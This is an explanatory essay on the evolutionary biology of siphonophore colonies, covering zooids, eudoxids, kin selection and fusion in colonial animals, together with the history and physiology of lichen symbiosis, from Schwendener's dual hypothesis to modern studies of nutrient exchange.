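### Why zooids are not quite organs

In their gene-expression study, Munro and colleagues accept that zooids function like organs but argue that they originated differently in evolution. A heart evolved as a part inside an animal, whereas zooids descend from whole polyps and medusae. Mapstone reports a suggestion that the bells evolved from reproductive medusae that stayed attached to the colony.

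Munro and colleagues add that zooids have many cells, internal regions and cell types of their own. These features distinguish zooids from organs less clearly, because a heart also has specialised cells and regions. The claim that zooids have their own cell types may also need revising. A meeting report, *Discoveries and innovations in cnidarian biology at Cnidofest 2024*, describes how Ahuja sequenced RNA from single cells of *Agalma elegans* and the man o' war. The cells grouped by type, such as muscle, gland or stinging cells, rather than by the zooid they came from. If this result is confirmed, zooids may differ largely in how they combine and use the same cell types. They would then be built more like organs, though still descended from whole animals.

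### Groups that break free

In *Nanomia*, no mature zooid can both feed itself and produce eggs or sperm, but in some siphonophores a small group of zooids can do both. In many calycophorans, such a group, called a cormidium, breaks off when it reaches the end of the stem and lives in the open sea. The detached group is now called a eudoxid. Gegenbaur traced eudoxids, then known as Eudoxiae, to longer siphonophores in 1853.

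A typical eudoxid has a bract, a feeding body with a tentacle, and a reproductive body. The bract protects the others and keeps the group afloat, while the feeding body supplies them all with food, so the eudoxid does not have to live on stored reserves. After releasing its first reproductive body, the eudoxid grows others, and it may continue doing so for several months.

Eudoxids can greatly outnumber the colonies that produce them. *Hydrographic Processes Driven by Seasonal Monsoon System Affect Siphonophore Assemblages* reports about 36 eudoxids of *Chelophyes appendiculata* per 100 cubic metres of water in the western North Pacific in February, but fewer than one parent colony. Its close relative *Chelophyes contorta* had very few eudoxids.

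Eudoxids produce new colonies through eggs and sperm rather than by budding. The larvae grow into long colonies, which bud the next eudoxids. Both forms can survive alone. The long colony can feed, swim and add new groups, but in these species it depends on the eudoxids to complete sexual reproduction.

Other calycophorans keep their cormidia attached for life, so zoologists have to establish whether a group of bodies can live alone for each species rather than infer it from general siphonophore anatomy. For the man o' war, the answer is still unknown. Its reproductive branches carry feeding bodies and small bells as well as reproductive bodies, and Totton found one branch less than 5 centimetres across with 2,400 reproductive bodies. Zoologists think that mature branches break off and that the bells may propel them, but nobody has seen a free one.

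In species whose eudoxids live free, the smallest self-supporting unit is a group of different zooids. A free eudoxid does not share food or nerve signals with its parent colony, so the products of one egg no longer form a single working body.

Researchers should count eudoxids as separate predators when estimating how many small crustaceans siphonophores eat, but should not count them separately when estimating genetic diversity, because many eudoxids in a sample may have come from the same colony and therefore from the same fertilised egg.

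## Why is there so little conflict inside a siphonophore?

The zooids of a siphonophore such as the man o' war all come from one fertilised egg. The egg grows into a single body, and the other zooids arise as buds that stay attached. NOAA, the American ocean agency, describes the zooids as genetically identical clones. Popular accounts often describe the man o' war as a team of different animals that joined together. Benningfield's *Portuguese Man-of-War* (2014), a University of Texas radio script, calls it a collection of "several different organisms that come together to make a single critter", although *Siphonophores*, a later script by the same writer, says that all the members come from one egg. If different organisms did come together, the man o' war would be a mixed-origin collective like a lichen, and each member would have its own line of descendants.

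Mental Floss also describes the zooids as genetically identical, but adds that they merge because they cannot survive on their own. This gets the order of events backwards. A swimming bell could lose its mouth only because it was already attached to zooids that ate.

For the man o' war, the evidence comes from preserved specimens. The smallest larva that Munro and colleagues mention in their study of the species' development was 2 millimetres long and had a float and a single feeding body with a tentacle. Larger specimens have progressively more buds, as we would expect if the colony grew by budding from one founder. No stage in the series looks like a gathering of separate animals.

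### Helping a clone and helping a stranger

Hamilton's rule, *rB* > *C*, explains why natural selection did not eliminate swimming bells, which make no eggs or sperm. Imagine an ancestral colony in which every bell both swims and makes eggs. A new gene variant makes some bells stop producing eggs and swim harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a bell leaves 10 fewer surviving offspring and the rest of the colony leaves 15 more.

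Between clones *r* is 1, so *rB* is 15. This exceeds the cost of 10, so selection favours the sterile bell. The bell's own copy of the variant dies with it, but the reproductive bodies carry the same variant without showing its effects and pass it on.

If the bell were attached to unrelated animals instead, *r* would be 0, so *rB* would be 0 however much the others gained. The variant would disappear along with the bells that carried it. Even among full siblings, *rB* would be only 7.5, which is less than the loss.

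An unrelated partner can still cooperate if enough of the benefit returns to it. Suppose that helping reduces its offspring by 10, but the stronger partnership then adds 12. Its net cost, *C*, is −2, and since 0 is greater than −2, selection favours helping even though *r* is 0.

West and colleagues describe two main ways in which helping another species can benefit the helper in return. The partners may share a fate, as in vertical transmission, or the host may treat its partners selectively. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid eliminate bacteria that fail to produce light. Without either mechanism, a partner that gained the 12 extra offspring without giving up 10 of its own would do better still.

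Close relatedness is not enough to produce a division of labour, because *B* also has to be large enough. A strawberry plant and its offshoots are clones with little conflict, but under Strassmann and Queller's scheme they cooperate too little to count as one organism, as Lenzen explains in *Tamed Conflict* (2019), a portrait of several evolutionary biologists. West and colleagues argue that specialisation is favoured when extra effort on one task brings increasing returns, or when two tasks interfere with each other. In some cyanobacteria, for example, certain cells photosynthesise while others capture nitrogen, apparently because oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the nitrogen-capturing enzyme. A stomach in the middle of a swimming bell might similarly obstruct the jet, but this is only a guess, and West and colleagues point out that biologists have seldom measured such trade-offs in particular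 species.

Shared interests also make signals more reliable. When sender and receiver gain from the same outcome, selection does not favour sending false signals or ignoring true ones. This may help explain why a siphonophore can coordinate its bells through a common set of nerves without any apparent safeguard against cheating.

### Mutations in a colony of clones

Even clones accumulate mutations. Most have little effect, but one that makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours can spread through the body and harm it, as happens in cancer. Strassmann told Lenzen that she finds it surprising, from an evolutionary standpoint, that cancer is not more common. Average relatedness can be misleading because two cells may match at almost every position in their DNA and still differ in the one gene that causes the conflict.

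In *Nanomia*, the effect of a mutation probably depends on where it occurs. Since the oldest zooids have few stem cells, a mutation in an old bell may not spread beyond it. A mutant stem cell in the growth zone could contribute to many new zooids, possibly including the reproductive bodies. This is an inference, since Siebert and colleagues did not trace individual stem cells and their descendants.

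Each colony starts from a single cell, and this bottleneck limits the damage from competition between cell lines. Suppose a mutant line takes over more than its share of the reproductive bodies but makes the colony swim badly. The mutants gain within that colony, but when a mutant egg founds a new one, they have no normal neighbours to outgrow. The whole new colony swims badly and does worse than colonies without the mutation. If a mixed clump of cells founded each colony instead, mutant and normal cells could keep competing in the next generation.

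Each generation starts from a single egg, so it begins nearly uniform genetically, but new mutations then add differences. The fertilised egg combines genes from two parents that are usually unrelated. Koos Boomsma, another biologist in Lenzen's portrait, points out that both sets of genes survive or perish together once the egg and sperm fuse.

Comparisons across the tree of life suggest that how a group forms matters. According to West and colleagues, permanent many-celled bodies have evolved only in lineages whose cells stay together after dividing. Slime moulds and other organisms that form groups by gathering separate cells have evolved only temporary bodies, even though the gathered cells can be very closely related.

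Biologists have observed budding in siphonophores much more closely than the genetic differences it leaves between zooids. In *Global genomics of the man-o'-war (Physalia) reveals biodiversity at the ocean surface* (2024), Church, Abedon and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 133 specimens and concluded that there are at least four species of man o' war. The DNA came largely from tentacle tips, according to the dataset's description, *Population genomics of Physalia* (2025), and the aim was to compare colonies, so the study provides little evidence about genetic differences between the zooids in one colony.

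Ahuja and colleagues assembled a reference genome from the combined DNA of their *Nanomia* colony, so a mutation confined to a few zooids would be easy to miss. Almost 64 per cent of the genome is repeated sequences, many of which appear to be young transposons, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new positions. If they are still active, they could create genetic differences between zooids. They could also cause conflict within the genome, because a transposon can multiply without benefiting the animal that carries it.

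The value *r* = 1 is therefore a sound inference from how the colony grows, not a result of comparing the zooids' genomes. These studies also did not measure *B* or *C*. A direct test would be to sequence several zooids of known age from one colony, including reproductive bodies, and check whether any mutant line was spreading.

### When colonies fuse

Another hydrozoan, *Ectopleura larynx*, does form colonies roughly as the radio script describes, though the members all belong to one species. It grows on docks and underwater rocks. A young colony buds four to six polyps and then largely stops budding, except to repair damage. After that it grows mainly when sexually produced young polyps settle on it and fuse with it, until they share a continuous gut.

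Chang, Orive and Cartwright (2018), in *Nonclonal coloniality*, compared the DNA of polyps within 19 colonies from Maine and Northern Ireland. They knew of no earlier genome-wide test of whether the polyps in any hydrozoan colony belonged to one lineage. Eighteen colonies contained clones, but 16 also contained less closely related polyps. Average relatedness within a colony was about 0.53, similar to that of full siblings, and most colonies included some unrelated pairs. At that relatedness, the imaginary sterile bell would fail Hamilton's test, since 0.53 × 15 is only about 8.

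The clones' DNA sequences were not quite identical. About 79 per cent of the variable positions differed in only one comparison, which suggests sequencing errors. Another 19 per cent had a repeated pattern that could reflect mutations during the colony's growth. This evidence is only tentative, but the same kind of comparison is needed for siphonophores.

Chang and colleagues suggest that competition for space favours large colonies even at the risk of internal conflict. The populations they studied also had little genetic diversity, which might leave the polyps unable to tell relatives from non-relatives. Other colonial animals are more selective.

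*Hydractinia*, a relative of siphonophores, often lives on hermit crabs' shells. If several larvae settle on one shell, their colonies eventually meet. Two genes, *Alr1* and *Alr2*, largely determine what happens next. They code for cell-surface proteins that can bind to matching proteins on another colony's cells. Both genes have many versions, or alleles, and biologists have described hundreds for *Alr2* alone.

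According to *Search for MHC/TCR-Like Systems in Living Organisms*, colonies fuse if they share at least one allele of each gene, fuse temporarily if they share an allele of only one gene, and reject each other if they share none. *Cnidarian Immunity and the Repertoire of Defense Mechanisms in Anthozoans* describes how rejecting tissues fire their stinging capsules and do not stick together. These genes have so many alleles that unrelated colonies rarely match, so a match is a reasonable sign of kinship.

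A matching colony can still be dangerous. In *Pluripotent, germ cell competent adult stem cells underlie cnidarian regenerative ability*, Varley, Horkan and colleagues (2023) investigated what a single *Hydractinia* stem cell can become. In *Hydra*, stem cells of this type make nerve cells and eggs or sperm, but apparently not the two layers of the body wall.

The researchers let stem cells from a fluorescent female colony migrate into a compatible male colony. They then cut away everything except a sliver of male tissue, less than a third of a millimetre long, that contained one female stem cell. They fused more than 120 pairs of colonies but could isolate such a sliver in only five cases, because the cells migrated unpredictably. In all five, the lone cell multiplied and its descendants formed skin, nerve cells, stinging cells and eggs. The eggs developed beside the male's sperm in the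 same reproductive polyps, and some grew into new colonies after the sperm fertilised them.

In all five cases the female's cells eventually took over, and the researchers found no male cells left in some of the polyps. One cell can therefore have a large effect, but the experiment does not show how often takeovers happen in nature, because the female line grew faster in the laboratory and the researchers helped it along by cutting away tissue with few or no female cells. If siphonophore stem cells have similar abilities, which the *Nanomia* work does not establish, a mutant cell in a growth zone could affect both the body and the next generation.

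The takeover of reproduction is better documented in *Botryllus schlosseri*, a colonial sea squirt and a relative of Huxley's salps. Its colonies spread over underwater surfaces and replace all their bodies every week. When two colonies touch, they can join their blood vessels. Fusion depends on a highly variable stretch of DNA called *fuhc* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023, *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*). Colonies fuse if they share at least one *fuhc* allele and otherwise reject each other.

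A parent and its offspring always pass this test. Two full siblings whose parents have four different alleles between them fail it only if they inherit different alleles from their mother and also from their father. Each of these has a one-in-two chance of happening, so a quarter of such pairs fail, even though they are as closely related on average as the pairs that pass.

After fusion, stem cells that make eggs and sperm travel through the shared blood vessels and compete for places in the newly forming bodies. Sometimes one colony's cells take every place, and the other colony's bodies keep feeding but produce only the winner's eggs or sperm. Biologists call this germ cell parasitism. The ability to win is heritable, and repeating the fusion with fresh pieces of the same two colonies gives the same result.

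Fentress and De Tomaso tested ten testes from each fused pair and found complete takeovers in 15 per cent of the compatible pairs they tried. In a dish, stem cells from the winning colonies migrated faster and in larger clusters. When the researchers injected labelled cells from winners and losers into losing colonies, the winners' cells were slightly more successful at reaching the sites where eggs and sperm develop.

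Separating the colonies does not always undo the takeover. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes experiments using inherited colours to trace the parents of each larva. After only a few days of fusion, some separated colonies kept producing the other colony's offspring for 15 generations of budding. In a few cases, all of a colony's offspring came from its former partner.

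*The Hydractinia cell atlas reveals cellular and molecular principles of cnidarian coloniality* reports that many biologists think colonies evolved recognition to prevent this kind of parasitism. The recognition genes of cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals, are unrelated to those of sea squirts, so recognition seems to have evolved more than once. This is consistent with a common danger but doesn't show which danger it was. Fusion has other dangers too. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* reports that one partner sometimes breaks down and disappears.

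A siphonophore that grows from one egg contains no cells from another colony that could compete for its reproductive bodies. A mouthless swimming bell and a feeding body that cannot swim both support the same eggs or sperm, so neither needs a separate benefit from its work. Because the colony is a fraternal union, with almost no genetic differences among its parts, it is useful for studying how far integration and the division of labour can go. It is a poor guide to how unrelated partners, such as a lichen's fungus and alga, resolve conflicts of interest.

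## How were lichens shown to be two organisms?

Before the 1860s, botanists did not know that the partners in a lichen come from separate lineages. Most thought lichens were a distinct kind of plant, as mosses are. The Swedish physician Erik Acharius, who founded the scientific classification of lichens, declared in 1810 that they formed a natural order separate from all other plants that reproduce by spores.

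Under a microscope, a thin slice of most lichens shows colourless threads called hyphae and a band of round green cells just below the upper surface. In 1825 the German physician Friedrich Wallroth named the green cells gonidia and took them for reproductive bodies. Similar cells form green films on damp walls and old lime trees. Wallroth thought these were brood cells that had escaped from lichens and failed to develop.

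In 1852 the French botanist Louis-René Tulasne reported that the green cells budded from the threads. This was an understandable mistake, because a thread often grips a green cell so closely that one seems to have grown from the other (Smith 1921, *Lichens*). Julius Sachs, later a leading plant physiologist, made the opposite mistake with *Collema*, a jelly-like lichen. He saw colourless threads running through *Nostoc*, a cyanobacterium that grows as beaded chains in jelly, and thought they looked like an invading fungus, but he decided that the *Nostoc* cells had produced them.

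### A fungus and its captives

In 1866 the German botanist Anton de Bary suggested two possible explanations for *Collema* and similar lichens. Either *Nostoc* and its relatives, which botanists then classed as algae, were immature lichens, or they were independent algae that took on the form of a lichen when a parasitic fungus grew into them.

The Swiss botanist Simon Schwendener, in *Die Algentypen der Flechtengonidien* (1869), chose the second explanation and applied it to every lichen. He had changed his mind gradually. In 1860 he drew a green cell as a side branch of a thread, but in September 1867 he told a meeting of Swiss naturalists that lichens might be fungi combined with algae. His theory became known as the dual hypothesis.

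Schwendener's evidence came mainly from the microscope. He matched the green cells of many lichens to free-living algae, often found in the same places. When he also stained lichens with iodine, the threads reacted as fungi do, while the walls of the green cells reacted like those of algae. The staining was useful evidence because it did not depend on the shape of the cells, which could change inside a lichen.

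Schwendener described a lichen as a colony of hundreds or thousands of individuals, in which one fungus ruled and captive algae made food for it and for themselves. He compared the fungus to a spider wrapping its prey in a web, but said the fungus kept the algae alive and made them multiply faster. Unlike Leuckart's siphonophore, this colony combined species from different major groups.

### Growing the green cells alone

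If the green cells were algae, they should be able to live without the fungus. The German botanist Speerschneider had already kept a thin slice of lichen moist and watched the green cells multiply while the threads died. In the late 1860s Famintzin and Baranetzky removed green cells from three lichens, including the common orange *Xanthoria parietina*. The cells divided and released swimming spores, as the free-living alga *Cystococcus* did. Baranetzky then grew the blue-green cells of two other lichens without the fungus.

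Schwendener accepted these results, but Famintzin and Baranetzky interpreted them differently. They agreed with Wallroth that the green cells were organs of the lichen, so they thought that *Cystococcus* was such an organ living outside the lichen and should no longer be listed as an independent plant. Their cultures could not decide between the two theories, because both predicted that the free-living cells would be the same as those in the lichen.

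A better test was to grow a lichen's fungal spore alone. Lichens produce spores in sacs, as many ordinary fungi do. If the threads made the green cells, the isolated spore should eventually produce some, but if the green cells were algae, it would need contact with an alga to form a complete lichen.

### The first attempts to make a lichen

In 1871, the German botanist Max Reess sowed *Collema* spores beside *Nostoc*. The threads from the spores died without *Nostoc*, but with it they entered its jelly, branched and formed a body like that of *Collema*. This body never produced fruiting bodies.

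Two years later the French botanist Édouard Bornet repeated the experiment with another species of *Collema*. His cultures grew at first, then stopped and died. He also sowed *Xanthoria* spores on green algae collected outdoors and saw the fungal threads attach themselves to the algal cells and begin to wrap around them. Mould and excess moisture ruined these cultures. Science News' *A partnership apart* describes modern images of the same behaviour, in which a fungal thread meets an alga and then forks into a network around it.

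Bornet's observations showed how a lichen could begin, but the early stages he saw might have led only to a fungus attached to algae. He also identified the kind of alga in species from 60 lichen genera, which made the resemblance much harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

Melchior Treub, at Leiden, took the spores and the green cells from different lichens. This was a useful precaution, because if the green cells were organs of the lichen, those of one species would not be expected to join with the threads of another. The threads branched repeatedly and enclosed the cells, but Treub did not obtain a lichen with properly formed layers either. Ernst Stahl, in *Beiträge zur Entwicklungsgeschichte der Flechten* (1877), acknowledged that opponents used these failures to deny that the cultures proved anything.

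### The case for a single plant

The opponents included some of the best-known lichen specialists. William Nylander, a Finnish botanist in Paris, was the leading classifier of lichens. Schwarz-Weig's *Life and Work of Simon Schwendener (1829-1919)* reports that Nylander called the theory *stultitia Schwendeneriana*, roughly "Schwendener's folly". In Britain, its most persistent critic was James Crombie, a Presbyterian minister who studied the British Museum's lichens.

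The best argument against the two-organism theory was that lichens seemed healthy. Botanists expected a parasite to weaken its host and often kill it, yet lichens could live for decades. George Thwaites had compared lichen cells to free-living algae in 1849, but in 1873 he asked who had ever seen the green cells suffer from the threads around them. They looked plump and fresh to him, and he suggested that a lichen might be one plant with two kinds of tissue growing side by side.

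This was a good objection to calling the fungus a parasite, and Smith agrees that simple parasitism could not explain how lichens live. But it was a weaker objection to the claim that lichens contained two organisms, because two organisms could live together without one destroying the other.

Crombie also argued that cells that look similar need not be identical. This objection was reasonable because botanists were comparing small, round cells with few distinctive features. In 1833, Friedrich Kützing had wrongly matched the green cells of *Xanthoria parietina* to an alga common on the same trees. Such errors made individual matches doubtful, but they could not explain why the cells divided and produced swimming spores on their own.

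The theory also threatened the classification of lichens. Schwendener put the number of species in Germany and Switzerland alone at more than a thousand, and specialists had classified them as a separate group of plants. If a lichen was a fungus with algae inside it, the group might belong among the fungi or have no place at all. Crombie complained that the theory would strip lichens of their position in the plant kingdom and turn them into a master fungus and "an imprisoned algal slave". Losing a familiar classification was a serious inconvenience, but it wasn't evidence about where the green cells came from.

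### Complete lichens from separate partners

Stahl chose the lichen *Endocarpon pusillum*, which made the experiment easier because its fruiting bodies contain algal cells as well as fungal spores. The algal cells are 2 to 4 thousandths of a millimetre across. When the fruiting bodies take up water, they shoot out the spores, sometimes several centimetres. Stahl caught the spores on glass plates and found 20 to 40 algal cells stuck to each spore.

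The spores sprouted at once if they were moist enough. Some of their threads attached to the algal cells, which grew much larger and turned deep green within days. The cultures eventually became complete lichens with fruiting bodies and new spores, so Stahl had followed the whole development that earlier experimenters had missed.

Stahl's algal cells came from a lichen's fruiting body, so someone who believed that they were organs could still say that he had only put two parts of a plant back together. He had recognised that raising two different lichens with the same kind of green cell would be a stronger test. He reported making three lichens in the laboratory, and de Bary concluded from his work that one species of alga could form lichens with several fungi. It would be strange for one plant's organ to help build plants of other species.

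The French botanist Gaston Bonnier supplied the remaining evidence in the 1880s by combining lichen spores with algae collected outdoors. He sprouted the spores in sterilised conditions and, for comparison, also grew the spores and algae separately. The spores alone produced only fungal threads, and the algae alone produced only algae. These controls made it unlikely that a stray piece of lichen had got in with the algae.

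Bonnier began growing *Xanthoria parietina* on bark in August 1884. By October 1886 it was several centimetres across and some of its lobes had fruiting bodies. He also grew *Opegrapha vulgata*, a lichen that lives on bark, and in two years it formed a complete body with fruiting bodies. Without algae, the same fungus formed a sizeable mat of threads in the bark but no fruiting bodies.

Some of Bonnier's cultures grew poorly or failed. *Parmelia acetabulum* reached only about 5 millimetres, and *Graphis elegans* barely began to form a lichen. He failed completely with *Collema* and *Ephebe*, two of the lichens that had led de Bary to raise the question in 1866. But these failures showed mainly that lichens are hard to grow, and the successful cultures, together with their controls, were strong evidence for the dual hypothesis.

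### Why the dispute lasted more than 20 years

Before 1877, no experiment had produced a complete lichen, so the opponents had reason to be cautious. After that, many of them ignored or dismissed the new evidence. Crombie wrote the article on lichens in the 1882 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without mentioning Stahl's successful cultures. When he discussed them two years later, he dismissed them.

Few botanists specialised in lichens, and most who did were classifiers, who feared that their subject would lose its independence. The evidence came largely from people who studied anatomy and development. Much of it was in German, although the Irish botanist William Archer published English summaries in 1873 and 1874. Sachs, who now accepted the theory, spread it through his textbook, which appeared in English in 1875. In 1878 Joseph Hooker, president of the Royal Society, said that Stahl's experiments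 had almost decided the question.

Opponents could also cite a rival theory. Arthur Minks, a German physician, claimed that the threads contained tiny green bodies that grew into the algal cells. The botanist Hugo Zukal showed that these were shrunken pieces of the threads' living contents, which looked green only because of the way light struck them. The British mycologist Mordecai Cooke was still promoting Minks's theory in 1890, though by then most botanists considered the matter settled.

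Fredrik Elfving reopened the question of whether lichens are two organisms in the early twentieth century. He examined slices of growing lichens and thought he saw the tips of threads swell and turn green. Smith replied that Elfving had no cultures to support this. A slice shows cells at only one moment, so it is poor evidence of which cell produced which.

### A word for living together

The dispute had combined the question of whether a lichen contained two organisms with the question of whether one harmed the other. In 1876 the German botanist Albert Frank separated these questions. He had studied lichens that grow inside bark and thought the relationship between the two organisms was more than simple parasitism. He proposed *Symbiotismus* as a general word for two species living on or in one another, whatever part each played.

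Another German botanist, Johannes Reinke, preferred the word "consortium", in which each partner had its own function. De Bary used "symbiosis" in an 1878 lecture, which Oulhen, Schulz and Carrier (2016) translated in *English translation of Heinrich Anton de Bary's 1878 speech*. They think Frank's word may have influenced de Bary, although he did not mention it in the lecture.

De Bary applied the word "symbiosis" both to parasites and their hosts and to partners that benefited each other, and he saw no sharp boundary between the two. Many people now use the word only for mutually beneficial partnerships. His broader meaning allowed a botanist to accept the dual hypothesis without first deciding whether the fungus harmed the algae.

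He also explained why lichens fitted the usual idea of parasitism so badly. A parasite is normally smaller than its host, but the fungus makes up most of a lichen, and the algae perhaps a tenth of it or less. The fungus was therefore the host by size, yet it depended on the algae for food. De Bary said that the algae could usually live alone, whereas the fungus soon died without them. That claim was too strong, since Alfred Möller published a study in 1887 on growing lichen fungi without algae.

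Lichens interested de Bary partly because researchers could separate the partners and reunite them. He contrasted lichens with *Azolla*, a small floating fern with cyanobacteria living in cavities in its leaves. Removing the cyanobacteria would damage the fern, so an experimenter could not easily tell which changes came from their loss. With a lichen, researchers could compare the partners before and after they joined and see how the association changed their shape.

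### Why a lichen has the name of its fungus

Once botanists accepted that lichens were partnerships, they had to decide what the existing names referred to. Under the international rules for naming algae, fungi and plants, a lichen's scientific name now refers to its main fungus. *Xanthoria parietina* is therefore strictly a fungus's name, although people also use it for the whole orange lichen. Its alga has a separate name.

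Naming lichens after the fungus is more practical because the fungus builds most of the body and produces the spores and fruiting bodies that classifiers rely on. One species of alga can occur in many different lichens, so naming them after the alga would give the same name to lichens that look quite different.

Jørgensen (2017), in *The development of lichenology in the history of botany*, credits J. B. Payer with first formally placing lichens among the fungi in 1848, before anyone had proposed the dual hypothesis. This classification became generally accepted only in the twentieth century, and DNA evidence supported it in 1995. Crombie's fears for the old classification proved justified, because lichen-forming fungi share a way of obtaining food but belong to several branches of the fungi rather than a single natural group.

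The naming rule does not determine how many organisms a lichen is. The website Ways of Enlichenment traces the view that lichens are not organisms to Schwendener, but his evidence showed only that a lichen's parts have separate ancestries, as an animal cell and its mitochondria do.

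## Do the algae in a lichen benefit from the fungus?

Schwendener pictured the fungus as the captor of its algae, and biologists still disagree about how right he was. The answer affects whether a lichen can count as an organism under Queller and Strassmann's definition, which requires partners that have evolved to benefit each other.

### What passes between the partners

In daylight the algae turn carbon dioxide into sugars and closely related sugar alcohols. *How to build a lichen* (Pichler, Muggia and colleagues, 2023) reviews how this carbon reaches the fungus. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers gave lichens radioactive carbon dioxide and traced the carbon from one partner to the other. The main compound exported depends on the photosynthetic partner. *Trebouxia*, the green alga in *Xanthoria* lichens, exports the sugar alcohol ribitol. *Trentepohlia*, another green alga, exports erythritol,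 and the cyanobacterium *Nostoc* exports glucose.

After the ribitol leaves the algal cell, fungal threads that press against the cell's wall or push into it take up the ribitol through transport proteins. The fungus converts it into two other sugar alcohols, arabitol and mannitol. This keeps ribitol levels in the fungus low, which may help more flow in. In *Ramalina yasudae*, the fungus also returns some carbon to the alga as arabitol, which seems to help the alga get rid of excess light energy as the lichen dries out.

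It is less clear whether the algae give up their sugar or the fungus extracts it. The alga from *Endocarpon pusillum*, the lichen that Stahl grew from its separate partners, released sorbitol, glucose and sucrose when researchers grew it with its fungus, but not when they grew it alone. So something from the fungus seems to trigger the release. The alga may have evolved to respond to a signal, or fungal enzymes may make its wall leakier. Only the first would be cooperation by the alga in Queller and Strassmann's sense.

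In August 2026, Beck, Bayer and colleagues published *Elemental composition, structure and amount of contact between Xanthoria parietina symbionts*, which measured how much the partners touch. They used X-rays to build a three-dimensional model of a tiny piece of the orange lichen, collected in Munich. Between 13 and 35 per cent of an algal cell's surface lay against fungal cells, with a mean of 22.5 per cent. Fungal cells close to algae had about twice the volume of those farther away. The walls of both partners tended to contain more nitrogen where they touched, perhaps because the proteins there are different. The contact figures come from a single specimen, and they show where nutrients could cross, but not how much crosses or in which direction.

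In return, the fungus supplies water and minerals, including phosphorus and iron that it extracts from the surface beneath it. When researchers rebuilt the lichen *Usnea hakonensis* from its separate partners, the fungus's genes for transporting nitrogen and phosphorus were more active than in the fungus alone. This is consistent with the fungus supplying both nutrients to the algae, but gene activity does not show that the nutrients reached them.

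The evidence for iron is more direct. Rock contains plenty of iron, but most of it barely dissolves. Many fungi release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron and make it easier to take up. *Siderophore production by the lichen fungus Xanthoria parietina supports its algal symbiont* (Happacher, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the orange lichen's fungus makes a siderophore called ferrichrome, both in the lichen and when it grows alone.

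To find out whether the alga can use ferrichrome, the researchers placed 100,000 algal cells at a time on a medium with very little iron and added a chemical that blocks one of the alga's likely ways of taking up iron. After 45 days the algae had hardly grown, even when given ordinary iron sulphate. With ferrichrome they did grow, and they grew best when it already carried iron. Their photosynthesis was also more efficient. Each treatment had three cultures.

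Without the blocking chemical, however, ferrichrome made only a marginal difference. It can rescue an alga starved of iron, but an alga that can get iron in other ways hardly needs it. Algae inside the thallus may be closer to starvation, because their minerals have to come through the surrounding fungus, but Happacher and colleagues did not follow iron through a living lichen. The experiment also does not show that the fungus evolved to make ferrichrome for the alga's benefit. Many fungi that have no algae make similar siderophores for their own use, so the alga could be using something the fungus would release anyway.

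The fungus also provides shade. The orange colour of *Xanthoria parietina* comes from parietin, a fungal pigment that protects the algae from strong light. Schulz, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) write in *Fungal Host Affects Photosynthesis in a Lichen Holobiont* that ultraviolet light causes the fungus to make parietin, and that plentiful ribitol from the algae makes it produce more. *Unveiling Lichen's Hidden Arsenal Against Multidrug Resistance* describes another benefit, a loop in which the fungus breathes out carbon dioxide and the algae use it in photosynthesis.

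### The case for controlled parasitism

The American lichenologist Vernon Ahmadjian argued that the relationship is controlled parasitism, in which the fungus lives off the algae but keeps them alive. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, a 2019 review by Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, cites his work for the finding that algae grow more slowly in lichens than on their own. The fungus also controls how often the algal cells divide and how large they grow.

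The partners do not depend on each other equally. Biologists have found many lichen algae living on their own, but *Microbiota manipulation through the secretion of effector proteins* notes that the fungi are rarely found without algae in nature. Even the fungi may not depend entirely on algal sugar, since many still have genes for enzymes that digest plant cell walls. The fungus would lose more than the alga if they separated, but that does not show that the alga was worse off for joining.

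Biologists have measured the effect on the algae more closely in other partnerships. The single-celled animal *Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae called *Chlorella*, which it can digest. Free *Chlorella* grew faster than those inside the animal at every light level researchers tested. The algae in corals double in about 3 days when free but take 70 to 100 days inside the coral. These cases make exploitation in lichens more plausible, but it could matter that corals and *Paramecium* keep their algae inside their own cells, while lichen algae remain outside the fungal cells.

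Palmqvist, Franklin and Näsholm (2017), in *Symbiosis constraints*, tested how far the fungus controls the flow of nutrients in *Peltigera aphthosa*, a leafy lichen with two photosynthetic partners, the green alga *Coccomyxa* and the cyanobacterium *Nostoc*. The *Nostoc* lives in small outgrowths on the thallus and turns nitrogen gas from the air into a form the other partners can use.

The researchers set out 200 thalli in a Swedish forest and divided them into five groups. They left one group unwatered. From late June to early October, they sprayed the others every morning with water alone or with water with added phosphorus, nitrogen or both. By the end, the nitrogen groups had received the equivalent of 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, compared with about 1 kilogram in the other sprayed groups.

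With the added nitrogen, the algal layer thickened and the amount of chlorophyll in the thallus more than doubled. But photosynthesis per unit area of lichen did not increase, and all the sprayed groups gained about the same weight, slightly over 40 per cent by October. The extra algae shaded one another and probably competed for carbon dioxide. Chitin, a material in fungal cell walls, fell from about 3 to 2.5 per cent of the thallus's weight, perhaps because the growing algae kept carbon that would otherwise have gone to the fungus.

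The evidence for control came from nitrogen isotopes. Nitrogen has a lighter and a heavier form, and chemical reactions in cells often favour the lighter one. In lichens that received no extra nitrogen, the algae contained proportionally less of the heavier form than the rest of the thallus, as would be expected if nitrogen from the *Nostoc* went through several steps in the fungus before reaching the algae. In the fertilised lichens, the proportion in the algae moved towards that of the fertiliser, which suggests that the algae were taking up the added nitrogen directly rather than through the fungus.

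Palmqvist and colleagues concluded that the fungus normally keeps tight control of the nitrogen supply. The isotope data are better evidence that nitrogen reaches the algae through the fungus than that the fungus rations it, since algae would also respond to fertiliser if nitrogen were simply scarce in the forest. The researchers thought the normal supply was ample, though, because this lichen has unusually dense algae. They did not grow *Coccomyxa* outside the lichen, so the experiment could not show whether the alga would have done better alone.

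The experiment did reveal a possible conflict of interest between the algae and the lichen. Algal cells can multiply without making the whole lichen grow faster, so limiting their numbers holds back the algae but does the lichen little harm. Such limits are common in symbioses, including those between animals and their microbes, and do not by themselves make the host a parasite.

### Better off than where?

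The case for mutualism starts with the idea that a fungus could let algae survive on exposed rock or bark by shielding them from heat, ultraviolet light and drought. *The diverse world within* says that the fungus mostly drives the partnership, but that the partnership lets both organisms live in a wider range of habitats.

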